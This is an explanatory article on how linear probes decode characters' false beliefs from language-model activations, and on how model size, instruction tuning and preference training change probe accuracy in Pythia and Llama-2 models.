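# How model size, instruction tuning and preference training change the decodability of characters' beliefs in language models

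## Belief states, linear probes and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which researchers can record and search for information about the text. Some researchers use stories in which a character has a false belief, and train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to predict from the activations what the character believes. The belief is considered *decodable* if the probe does better than chance on stories it was not trained on.

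Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others *theory of mind*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading language models match people on many written tests of this ability, but small changes to a test's format can undo the performance. Probing tests whether a belief can be decoded from a model's internal activations, so it can detect information that the model's answers don't reflect.

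It is much less clear where decodable beliefs come from. Models range in size from millions to many billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each model goes through several kinds of training, the longest on raw text. Size and training could each affect how well beliefs can be decoded, and so could the probe, which is also trained.

### One story, two beliefs

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find the age at which children begin to understand other people's beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally missed the move and still believes the ball is there. A child who answers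 "the box" is reporting where the ball is.

Experiments on language models need many such stories. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) presents BigToM, a set of 5,000 test items. The stories follow a template with slots for the setting, something the character wants, something she perceives, the belief she forms from it, an event that changes the world, and whether she perceives that event. GPT-4 filled the template 200 times, writing one sentence per slot, and the researchers combined the sentences into 25 versions of each story. They estimate that about 3% of the stories contain common-sense errors.

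In one of these stories, Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk in the pitcher for almond milk. The last sentence says either that Noor sees the swap or that she does not, and the rest of the story is the same in both versions.

A *belief state* is what an agent in a story takes to be true at a particular point. Probing studies track two of these. The *protagonist belief* is what Noor takes to be true, given what she saw, and the *oracle belief* is what a reader who has the whole story knows to be true. Some papers call the oracle belief the model's own belief, but this is an interpretation, since the label is based only on what is true in the story.

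To make a probing item, the researcher puts a plain statement after the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", with no question and no instruction. Each item then carries two labels, one per agent. Noor's story yields four items:

| Ending | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor (protagonist)? | True for the oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | True | True |
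| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | True | False |

The oracle column depends only on the statement, because the swap happens in both versions. The protagonist column also depends on the ending, because Noor's label matches the oracle's when she sees the swap and is the opposite when she does not. Noor's label is therefore harder to recover than the oracle's, since it requires combining two facts from different sentences.

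### Where the activations come from

Current language models are transformers. The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between positions, a feed-forward block processes each position separately, and both add their output to the vector. Engineers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Leaving out the feed-forward block, layer $l$ does the following:

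$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream as it enters the layer. For each head $h$, the matrix $P$ maps the stream into a much shorter vector, $\mathrm{Att}$ brings in information from other positions, and $Q$ maps the result back to full length before the head adds it to the stream.

The length of the stream vector is the model's *width*. Meta's Llama-2 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 in its 7-billion-parameter version, and 80 layers and a width of 8,192 in its 70-billion-parameter version. Models with more parameters usually have more layers and greater width, but there are exceptions. In the Pythia family, the 1-billion-parameter model has twice the width of the 410-million-parameter model but fewer layers (16 against 24). A bigger model can therefore be deeper, wider or both, and a wider one also gives the probe more input values.

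Researchers can take activations from the output of a single attention head or from the whole residual stream. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream because it gathers the output of the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks and feeds directly into the model's prediction. In both cases, researchers read the vector at the final token. Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the vector at the last position can reflect the complete story and statement.

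### How a probe works

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who used it to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. For beliefs the procedure runs like this. The researcher feeds the model one story with one statement, records the activation vector $a$ at the final token, and repeats this for all the items. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The researcher then fits a logistic regression on part of the items:

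$$z = W a + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$W$ holds one weight for each number in $a$, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true for the chosen agent. Fitting finds the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The probe classifies an item as True if $p$ is above one half. Its accuracy is the share of correct answers on items not used for fitting. The protagonist and the oracle have separate probes, fitted on the same activations.

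A made-up case with only two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Let the four Noor items give these vectors:

- sees the swap, almond milk: (1.2, 0.9)
- sees the swap, oat milk: (−0.8, −1.1)
- does not see the swap, almond milk: (0.9, −1.0)
- does not see the swap, oat milk: (−1.1, 0.8)

Suppose fitting on other stories gives $W$ = (0.5, 2) and $b$ = −0.1 for the protagonist label. For the unseen swap and the almond statement, $z$ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 2 × (−1.0) − 0.1 = −1.65, so $p$ is about 0.16 and the probe outputs False. This is correct because Noor still believes the milk is oat milk. For the oat statement, $z$ = 0.95 and $p$ is about 0.72, so the probe correctly outputs True. The two items in which she sees the swap give $z$ = 2.3 and −2.7, and the probe classifies all four items correctly. An oracle probe with weights (2, 0) and no constant would recover the oracle label from the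 same four vectors.

Suppose instead that the second number encodes only whether Noor saw the swap, while the first still encodes whether the statement fits the facts. The four items then sit at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Noor's label is True at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and False at the other two corners, so no straight line separates the True items from the False ones. Logistic regression on these points converges to zero weights and gives every item a probability of one half. The two numbers together determine Noor's belief, but it is not linearly decodable from them. When a linear probe does succeed on the protagonist label, the network has probably already combined the two into a single direction.

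Chance accuracy for either label is 50%, because half the items are true for each agent. For a classifier that predicts both labels at once, chance accuracy is 25%, because the four combinations are equally common.

A high score shows that a linear rule can extract the information from the model's activations, but the model may not use that information. The researcher supplied the labels and chose the weights, and the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limitations of the method. To test whether a direction matters, researchers have to change the activations along it and check whether the model's answers change.

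### From base model to tuned model

The order of the training stages matters for any claim about where belief decodability comes from. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the network's parameters to make each next token in a very large body of text more probable. Pythia's developers used 300 billion tokens and Llama-2's used 2 trillion. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to answer requests.

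The next stage is *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer continues training the model on instructions paired with good responses. Many developers then add *preference training*, which pushes the model towards responses that human raters, or a reward model that stands in for them, prefer. The two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Tuned models* include both those trained with SFT and then RLHF, such as Meta's Llama-2 chat models, and those trained with SFT only, such as a chat version of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

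Tuning of this kind changes a model's parameters but not its architecture, so the base and tuned versions have the same layers and width. A researcher can run both on the same story, record activations from the same layer at the same token, and compare how well a probe does on each. Some developers also publish *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters saved during training, which allow the same comparison within a single stage.

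### The first belief probes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran the experiment that later studies build on in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested two models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, on BigToM stories of the Noor type, leaving out the sentence that states the character's initial belief. They recorded the output of every attention head at the final token and fitted separate probes for each head to find where in the network information about beliefs is located.

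For Mistral they repeated the fitting over 100 random splits of the data and averaged the scores. The best heads came out as follows, in per cent, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets:

| Label | Best head | Mean accuracy | When the character's belief is true | When it is false | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | layer 14, head 31 | 97.8 (97.5–98.1) | 97.7 | 97.8 | 50 |
| Protagonist | layer 10, head 16 | 78.3 (77.4–79.2) | 80.7 | 76.2 | 50 |
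| Both at once | layer 12, head 27 | 79.0 (77.6–80.4) | 84.0 | 75.3 | 25 |

The oracle label can be decoded from many heads outside the earliest layers, and the ten best all score above 97%. For the protagonist label, most heads do no better than chance, and only a small group in the middle layers stands out. The paper's main text reports over 80% for this group, but the best head averages 78.3% over 100 splits. The average is more reliable because a head can score well on a single split by luck.

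Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against a threshold of 75% instead of 50%, and all ten were significantly above it after a correction for multiple testing. The higher threshold is useful because, on the square of the earlier example, a line can get three of the four corners right and so reach 75% without any direction for Noor's belief. Such a line would score 100% on one of the two endings and 50% on the other. The best protagonist head scores 80.7% and 76.2%, so it does not appear to use that shortcut.

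DeepSeek-7B-Chat showed the same lean towards the oracle, though the paper gives its scores only in plots. When Bortoletto and colleagues reproduced the work, they found that Zhu and colleagues had raised every accuracy below 50% to 50% in these plots. The scores below 50% came from overfitting in the early layers, and raising them doesn't affect the results for the best heads.

The joint probe's results should be interpreted more cautiously. The probe is a four-way version of logistic regression that assigns each item to one of the four combinations of labels, and Zhu and colleagues read its success as a sign that single heads encode how the two agents' beliefs relate. A joint answer is correct only if it is correct about Noor, so the joint probe on head 27 of layer 12 got the protagonist label right at least 79.0% of the time. Yet that head is not among the ten best for the protagonist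 label alone, the weakest of which scored 76.5%. Both results are possible because each corner of the square is a separate class in the four-way task. A linear rule can identify all four corners from "the statement fits the facts" and "Noor saw the swap", even if nothing in the activation represents Noor's belief. A good joint score is therefore weaker evidence of a represented belief than a good protagonist score, even though chance accuracy is lower in the joint task. Zhu and colleagues also found that small non-linear classifiers, which can solve the square, raised accuracy overall, which is consistent with this explanation.

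Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. Without steering, Mistral answered 95% of the two-option questions correctly when the character had seen the change (true belief) and 33% when she had not (false belief). The second figure is well below chance, so Mistral mostly answered according to the facts rather than the character's belief. They then steered the model by shifting the output of the 16 most informative heads along a chosen direction while it generated its answer. A random direction left false-belief accuracy at 33%. The direction from the protagonist probe gave 30%, and they suggest that the oracle signal may have overpowered it. The direction that the joint probe had learned for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" raised false-belief accuracy to 66% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85%.

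On DeepSeek, the same kind of steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories on which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, compared with a rise from 31% to 58% in Mistral. So steering improved Mistral's handling of the task, but in DeepSeek it mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The Mistral directions also worked on a different set of stories, ToMi, where they raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, and they left scores on a general knowledge test unchanged. Steering along the protagonist direction had no effect, even though a probe could decode the protagonist's beliefs.

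*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses the same pair of probes on each attention head, one for the protagonist's belief and one for the oracle's, in models that process video as well as text. It reports that many heads capture the protagonist's belief.

The 2024 experiment could not measure the effects of size or tuning, because both of its models had about seven billion parameters and had been tuned before they were probed. The protagonist accuracy of 78.3% in Mistral-7B-Instruct could have several explanations. If the belief direction formed in pretraining, the base version of Mistral-7B should score about the same under the same probe. If instruction tuning created it, the base version should score near 50%. A score in between would suggest that tuning sharpened something already there. Comparing Mistral with DeepSeek cannot distinguish these explanations, because the two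 models differ in both training text and tuning recipe. Measuring the effect of size requires models of several sizes from one family, trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues left to future work how these representations develop during training and how they behave in more complex models. Bortoletto and colleagues studied size and tuning in 12 models, base and tuned, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

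## Probe accuracy in models of different sizes

Bortoletto and colleagues compared eight base models, five Pythia and three Llama-2, and four tuned versions of them. The developers trained every size within a family on the same number of tokens, so training volume can't explain why one size scores higher than another in that family.

| Base model | Width | Layers | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
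|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 6 | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 24 | 300 billion | 730 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 300 billion | 300 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 300 billion | 43 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 36 | 300 billion | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 40 | 2 trillion | 150 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 80 | 2 trillion | 29 |

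All the models read items from BigToM's Forward Belief task, the kind of story that Zhu and colleagues had used.

Bortoletto and colleagues fitted one protagonist probe and one oracle probe to the residual stream at every layer. For Llama-2-70B this takes 80 probes per agent, whereas probing each attention head separately would take 5,120. They penalised large weights, allowed up to 1,000 fitting steps and used a single random seed.

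### Accuracy from layer to layer

The oracle probes approach 100% accuracy within the first layers, and do so earlier in larger models. Pythia-70M reaches 95% with less than 0.6% of the parameters of Pythia-12B. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, the first version of the study, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) concluded that even small models can represent beliefs from an all-knowing perspective.

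A simpler process could also explain the high oracle accuracy. In Noor's story, the oracle label is True whenever the statement names the milk that the coworker put into the pitcher. A probe can get this right if the activation encodes whether the statement matches the milk that was swapped in. Six layers might do that by comparing a few words, without tracking what is in the pitcher as the story goes on. High oracle accuracy therefore shows that the models process the statement in relation to the story, but it is weak evidence that they track the state of the world.

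The protagonist probes behave differently. In most of the models, their accuracy is very low in the early layers, below the 50% expected by chance, and rises in the middle layers. A late rise makes sense for this label, because the model has to combine the content of the statement with whether Noor saw the swap. Bortoletto and colleagues plotted accuracy against relative depth so that a model with 6 layers and one with 80 can share an axis.

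In the first version of the study, Bortoletto and colleagues suggested that scores fall below 50% because early layers are still combining single tokens into larger units of meaning. In the later version, they traced the low scores to overfitting, which often set in within the first ten fitting steps. When they stopped fitting the Llama-2-7B-chat probes before the tenth step, the probes performed at chance. So the dip comes from the fitting procedure, and the early layers seem to contain no usable linear signal for the protagonist's belief. Bortoletto and colleagues kept the low scores in their plots because choosing a separate stopping point for every probe would have taken a lot of computation.

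The probes can easily overfit. Four items for each of BigToM's 200 stories give at most 800 items, fewer than the width of every model except Pythia-70M. A linear probe with more inputs than examples can usually fit any labelling of those examples.

Ordinary overfitting would pull a probe down to 50%, not below it. The square from the Noor example suggests how a probe could do worse. Suppose an early layer encodes separately whether the statement fits the facts (the first number) and whether Noor saw the swap (the second). Suppose also that three of a story's four items are in the fitting set and the fourth is in the test set. For any linear rule, the three known scores determine the score $z$ of the fourth:

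$$z(1,1) = z(1,-1) + z(-1,1) - z(-1,-1)$$

Noor's labels at the three known corners are False, False and True. If the probe has memorised them as −1, −1 and +1, the fourth corner gets −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so the probe outputs False when the correct label is True. The same thing would happen whichever corner is missing, so the probe would systematically misclassify held-out items. This can happen only when items from the same story are on both sides of the split, so splitting the data by whole stories would prevent it.

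### The best score of each base model

Bortoletto and colleagues compared model sizes using each model's most accurate protagonist probe, whichever layer it came from. They plotted these accuracies without listing them, but the Llama-2 plots allow estimates to within about a point. The axis for the three chat models has marks from 82% to 92%, so the 7-billion-parameter model must score near 82% and the 70-billion-parameter model near 92%. The three scores fall on a straight line when plotted against parameter count, and 13 billion is about a tenth of the way from 7 to 70 billion, which puts the 13-billion-parameter model near 83%.

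The plots also give the gap between each chat model and its base model, which is 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. Subtracting these gaps gives the base models' scores:

- Llama-2-7B: about 62%
- Llama-2-13B: about 72%
- Llama-2-70B: about 87%

Bortoletto and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the base models' scores and reported an $R^2$ of 0.98, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for. A logarithmic curve fitted to the estimates of 62, 72 and 87 also has an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the estimates are consistent with the reported fit.

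In their main text, however, they report an accuracy of "around 80%" for Llama-2-13B, which is closer to the tuned model's 83% than to the 72% that the plots imply for the base model. This changes the comparison with Pythia-12B, for which they report approximately 60%. The gap between the two base models is about 20 points based on the text and about 12 based on the plots.

For Pythia, the axis marks run from 20% to 60%. Pythia-12B is at the top, and Pythia-70M must be at the bottom, with its best protagonist probe scoring roughly 20%. On a two-way question, reversing that probe's answers would raise its accuracy to roughly 80%, so the score can't mean that the model contains less information than one whose probe scores at chance. It probably reflects a systematic error of the kind described above.

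Against a 50% threshold, all three Llama-2 base models show some decodability, but only Llama-2-70B exceeds the 75% threshold that Zhu and colleagues used. A probe that imperfectly combines the two simpler facts could produce the scores of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and every Pythia base model. On this evidence, Llama-2-70B is the only base model whose scores support a linear representation of the protagonist's belief.

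### What the fitted curves can establish

Bortoletto and colleagues described the rise with two different laws. For the base models of both families, accuracy grows with the logarithm of size, so each doubling of the parameter count adds the same number of points. For the Llama-2 chat models it grows linearly, so each extra billion parameters adds the same number of points. With the estimated scores, and with $s$ for the number of parameters in billions, the two Llama-2 curves are

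$$A_{\text{base}}(s) = 43.2 + 10.4 \ln s, \qquad A_{\text{chat}}(s) = 80.9 + 0.158\, s$$

In the base curve, a doubling of size adds 10.4 × ln 2, or about 7 points.

Each curve rests on three models. It has two adjustable numbers, a level and a slope, and two numbers are enough to pass exactly through any two points. Only one piece of information remains to test the shape, so a high $R^2$ means much less than it would with twenty models. Suppose that accuracy had nothing to do with size and that the three scores were independent draws from one normal distribution. The probability of getting an $R^2$ of at least $q$ would then be

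$$P(R^2 \ge q) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{q}$$

Three unrelated scores would give an $R^2$ above $q$ = 0.5 half the time. Their $R^2$ would exceed the 0.98 reported for the base models about 9% of the time. The 1.00 reported for the chat models could be as low as 0.995 before rounding, and unrelated scores would exceed that about 4.5% of the time.

This calculation tests only whether size matters at all. A comparison of several curves on the same estimated scores shows that telling one shape from another is harder still. For the S-shaped curve in the table, the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln(A/(100-A))$, are a straight line in $\ln s$, which for the base models is $-0.65 + 0.60 \ln s$. Unlike the other two curves, this one can never exceed 100%.

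| Llama-2 models | Curve | $R^2$ | Largest miss, in points | Accuracy at 500 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | logarithmic (as reported) | 0.98 | 2.0 | 108% |
| Base | straight line | 0.90 | 4.2 | 235% |
| Base | S-shaped | 0.99 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Chat | straight line (as reported) | 1.00 | under 0.1 | 160% |
| Chat | logarithmic | 0.97 | 1.0 | 101% |
| Chat | S-shaped | 0.94 | 1.5 | 96% |

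For the chat models, the straight line and the logarithmic curve differ by about one point at 13 billion parameters, and there is little other evidence for the line. The line fits the three points almost exactly because the estimate for the 13-billion-parameter chat model assumes that they lie on a line. For the base models, the S-shaped curve fits the three scores more closely than the reported logarithmic curve.

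Differences this small are well within the noise. Zhu and colleagues averaged the accuracy of their best protagonist head over 100 random splits and gave a 95% interval of ±0.9 points. If that is the usual interval for a mean, accuracy on single splits has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (0.9 / 1.96 × √100). Bortoletto and colleagues probed the residual stream rather than single heads, but they used the same stories and only one random seed, so each of their scores probably has an error of similar size.

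Neither reported law can hold far beyond the range of model sizes it was fitted to. The logarithmic curve for the base models reaches 100% accuracy at about 230 billion parameters, and the straight line for the chat models reaches it at about 120 billion. Both exceed 100% for larger models. The line also gives 81% accuracy for a model with no parameters. Any curve that describes accuracy over a wide range of sizes has to flatten before 100%, and three models between 7 and 70 billion parameters are too few to determine where the flattening begins.

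The direction of the effect is better supported. Llama-2-70B scores about 25 points higher than Llama-2-7B. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the gap is almost four times that size. The 10-point gap between the 7-billion and 13-billion models is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it is suggestive at best.

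The logarithmic fit for the five Pythia base models has an $R^2$ of 0.96. With five data points, an $R^2$ that high would arise by chance in less than 1% of cases, so the relation between accuracy and size is much better supported than in Llama-2. But it is unclear what is growing. A logarithmic curve from 20% at 70 million parameters to 60% at 12 billion crosses 50% at roughly 3 billion. Below that size the probes are wrong more often than right, and a rise from 20% to 40% isn't a gain in information about Noor's belief. Only the rise between about 3 and 12 billion parameters could reflect a growing signal, and it covers about 10 percentage points and two of the five models.

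Some of any gain in accuracy could also come from the probing itself. A larger model gives the probe more input values and usually has more layers, so there are more chances for one of them to score high.

### Model size and training volume

Parameter count can't fully explain probe accuracy, because Llama-2 and Pythia models of similar size score differently. Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B have the same width (5,120) and nearly the same number of layers (40 and 36), yet Llama-2-13B scores about 12 points higher. The Llama-2 base curve gives 69% at 12 billion parameters, still 9 points above Pythia-12B, so the extra billion parameters explain little of the gap. Probe size can't explain it either, because the models' equal width means their probes have the same number of inputs.

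Bortoletto and colleagues think training volume probably caused the gap, since Meta trained Llama-2 on nearly seven times as many tokens. That is plausible, but their design can't test it, because the models that differ in training volume also come from different families. The families differ in training text and other details of training, which could also contribute to the gap.

The test stories may also favour Llama-2. Pythia's training text is public, so Bortoletto and colleagues could rule out that it contained BigToM. They could not rule this out for Llama-2, which came out after BigToM. If its training text included some of the stories, the Llama-2 scores would overstate how well the models handle new ones.

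The number of training tokens per parameter does not explain the scores either. Pythia-12B and Llama-2-70B had similar ratios, about 25 and 29, but their best probes reach about 60% and 87%. Pythia-70M had by far the highest ratio in the set and the lowest score. Size and the total amount of training together could explain the eight models' scores, but so could size and Meta's choice of training text.

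Separating the effect of training volume from that of training text would require probing one model at several points during pretraining, with its architecture and training text fixed while the number of tokens grew. If protagonist accuracy were still rising at the end of pretraining, volume would be a credible cause of the gap between the families. If accuracy levelled off early, the text or the training recipe would be the more likely cause.

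### Size comparisons with other kinds of probe

Other researchers have compared probes across model sizes, using labels other than a character's belief. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict what a model would do. In their main setting, the model gets a multiple-choice question, writes an explanation and then answers. The probe predicts that answer from the activation at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. With activations from layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes beat random guessing on all eight question sets, though by very different margins.

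They then probed several layers of Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes did consistently better on the larger models. Ashok and May suggest that probes can more easily read the information in the activations of more powerful models.

This agrees with the direction of the belief results, but the comparison is limited because the labels differ. In BigToM the story fixes the label, so Noor's belief is the same whichever model reads about her. In the experiment by Ashok and May, the label is whatever answer the model goes on to give. A larger model may settle on its answer earlier, or change course less often while it writes the explanation, which would make its behaviour easier to predict even if its activations were no easier to decode in general. Ashok and May's probes could predict what the model would answer, but probes trained to predict whether the answer would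 be incorrect were close to chance.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, come closer to characters' beliefs, since belief is one of ten concepts they probed. They fitted a linear probe to every attention head in four tuned models of different sizes, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their belief items come from FANToM, a benchmark that tests theory of mind in conversations. Each item is a question followed by an answer, which the probe classifies as correct or incorrect.

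That label marks whether an answer is right. Unlike the protagonist label in BigToM, it does not distinguish what a character believes from what is true in the story. A probe could score well by detecting that an answer fits the conversation, so a high score would not show that the model represents the character's belief separately from the truth.

Chen and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all the heads in each layer and found similar curves for the same concept in models of different sizes. Accuracy for belief was highest in the middle layers and weak in the early and late ones. Protagonist accuracy in Pythia and Llama-2 also rises in the middle layers. The pattern may partly come from the test material, because belief and self-reflection, the only two concepts that show it, both have items from FANToM. Averaging over heads can also hide differences between larger and smaller models.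 Zhu and colleagues found that only a small group of heads carried the protagonist signal, so a larger model's best heads could be much more accurate than a smaller model's while the averages stayed nearly the same.

Size made a clearer difference when Chen and colleagues steered models of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Stronger steering markedly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one method sometimes reduced the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Instruct's accuracy on belief questions to zero. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most stable of the three. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models are more resilient, but the same steering strength may not disturb models of different widths equally. For most concepts and models, steering did not improve the answers at any strength.

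## Probe accuracy before and after instruction tuning and preference training

A base model and its tuned version give the probe the same number of inputs and the same choice of layers, unlike models of different sizes. Bortoletto and colleagues compared four such pairs. Three consist of a Llama-2 base model and its chat version (SFT, then RLHF), and the fourth consists of Pythia-6.9B and a version trained only with SFT, on open instruction datasets. They fitted new probes for each model on the same stories.

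The oracle probes were already close to 100% accurate on the base models, so tuning could barely improve them. With the protagonist probes, Bortoletto and colleagues report gains of up to 29% on Llama-2-7B-chat and 26% on Pythia-6.9B-chat, but they call the improvement at 70 billion parameters marginal.

### How large the gains are

They don't state whether these are percentage points or relative increases. A gain of 29% on a score of 50% would give 79% in the first case and 64.5% in the second. The plots settle the question for Llama-2-7B. Its best base probe scores about 62% and its best chat probe about 82%. At the layer where the chat model reaches 82%, the base model's score $b$ can be at most 62%, so the relative gain at that layer is at least

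$$\frac{82 - b}{b} \ge \frac{82 - 62}{62} \approx 32\%$$

The largest relative gain therefore cannot be 29%, unless the plotted scores are off by far more than a point. The gain at that layer is at least 20 percentage points, so it could reach 29 points at some layer. The figures must be percentage points, taken at the layer where the gap between the two models is widest.

That makes 29 a less useful number than it looks. The chat model never scores above 82%, so the base model can't have scored above 53% at the layer with the widest gap. The 29 points compare a working probe with one that was at chance or below it, and scores below chance come from overfitting. The gap between each model's best layer is a safer measure:

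| Pair | Tuning | Best base probe | Best tuned probe | Gain in points | Largest gain at any layer | Share of base errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SFT, then RLHF | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 29 | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | SFT, then RLHF | 72% | 83% | 11.2 | not given | 40% |
| Llama-2-70B | SFT, then RLHF | 87% | 92% | 5.0 | "marginal" | 38% |
| Pythia-6.9B | SFT only | about 56% | about 60% | about 4 | 26 | about 9% |

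The Pythia row uses rougher estimates. The base score comes from the logarithmic curve for that family, and the tuned score comes from a remark by Bortoletto and colleagues that the tuned model's probes are on par with those of Pythia-12B, which reach about 60%. If the remark applies to the best layers, tuning adds only a few points at those layers. The base model must then have scored 34% or less at the layer where the gap is 26 points. A probe that is wrong two times out of three has picked up a systematic error, so most of the 26 points could come from that error disappearing.

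Bortoletto and colleagues found that the tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model outperforms the 13-billion-parameter base model. The margin is about 10 points on the plotted scores, but only about 2 if the base model scores "around 80%", as the main text reports. Based on the curve fitted to the three base models, a Llama-2 base model would need about 42 billion parameters to match the tuned model's 82%, six times as many as the tuned model has.

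The best-layer gains are also noisy. The standard error of a difference between two scores is roughly 6.5 points. The gain is three standard errors at 7 billion parameters, 1.7 at 13 billion, and less than one at 70 billion. The true standard errors may be somewhat smaller, because both models in a pair read the same stories with the same random seed.

Bortoletto and colleagues plotted probe accuracy by layer but did not list the values. The curves have the same general shape for base and tuned models. The early-layer probes overfit in both, so any real gain from tuning must be in the middle layers or later.

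### Chat models reading plain text

Developers train chat models on text in a fixed layout, called a *chat template*, with special markers where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models have no such training. Anyone comparing the two must either give both the same plain text, which puts the chat model outside its usual format, or give the chat model its template, which changes the input along with the model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem with answers to false-belief questions. The researchers gave base and tuned models the same prompt, then retested 21 tuned models in their own templates in case the shared prompt had put them at a disadvantage.

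The example prompts in Bortoletto and colleagues' paper are plain text, with "Story:" before the story, "Belief:" before the statement, and no template markers. The paper describes no separate format for the chat models, so they apparently achieved their higher scores in a format they were not tuned on. If that format held them back, the real gain is larger than the measured one.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested how much a chat template could matter for a different label, the truth of factual statements. They fitted linear probes to 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text, then applied them to new statements placed inside a user's message in the chat template. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at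 layer 56 and 0.99 for Qwen-3-8B-Instruct at layer 24, compared with about 0.98 when the format stayed the same. The probe's direction carried over to the template, but its offset (the constant $b$) shifted.

A shifted offset can reduce a probe's accuracy to chance without any loss of information. In the made-up Noor example, the protagonist probe gave the two true items scores $z$ of 2.3 and 0.95 and the two false items −1.65 and −2.7. If a template lowered every score by 3, all four would be negative, and the probe would output False each time and be 50% accurate. But both true items would still score above both false ones, so the AUC would be 1.

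This doesn't directly threaten the belief comparison, because Bortoletto and colleagues fitted and tested each probe in one format. A more worrying result from Sturgeon and colleagues is that, in the Llama model, the plain-text probe fell to chance under the template at layers 24 to 30 of 80, or 30% to 38% of the way through the network. The best protagonist head that Zhu and colleagues found in Mistral, at layer 10 of 32, is at about the same relative depth, where a plain-text score may poorly predict a probe's accuracy in a templated chat model. The study by Sturgeon and colleagues can't show whether a template changes the gap between base and tuned models, because both of its models were instruction-tuned. It also probed the truth of factual statements, which is closer to the oracle label than to Noor's belief.

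### Instruction tuning and preference training

The four pairs show the joint effect of SFT and RLHF on Llama-2 and the effect of SFT alone on one Pythia model. Bortoletto and colleagues did not probe any model before and after RLHF alone, so its separate effect is unmeasured. Subtracting the Pythia gain from the Llama gain would not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two families differ in pretraining and in the instruction data used for SFT. The largest gains also come from layers where the base probes did badly, possibly for different reasons in each family.

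The Pythia pair shows that a large gain at a single layer does not require RLHF. It is much weaker evidence that SFT alone makes Noor's belief linearly decodable, since the tuned model seems to reach only about 60%, below the 75% that a linear probe can reach without any direction for her belief. The pair also includes only one tuned model, trained on one mixture of instruction data, so it cannot show whether the gain depends on what the examples contained. Bortoletto and colleagues list the type of fine-tuning data as a subject for future work.

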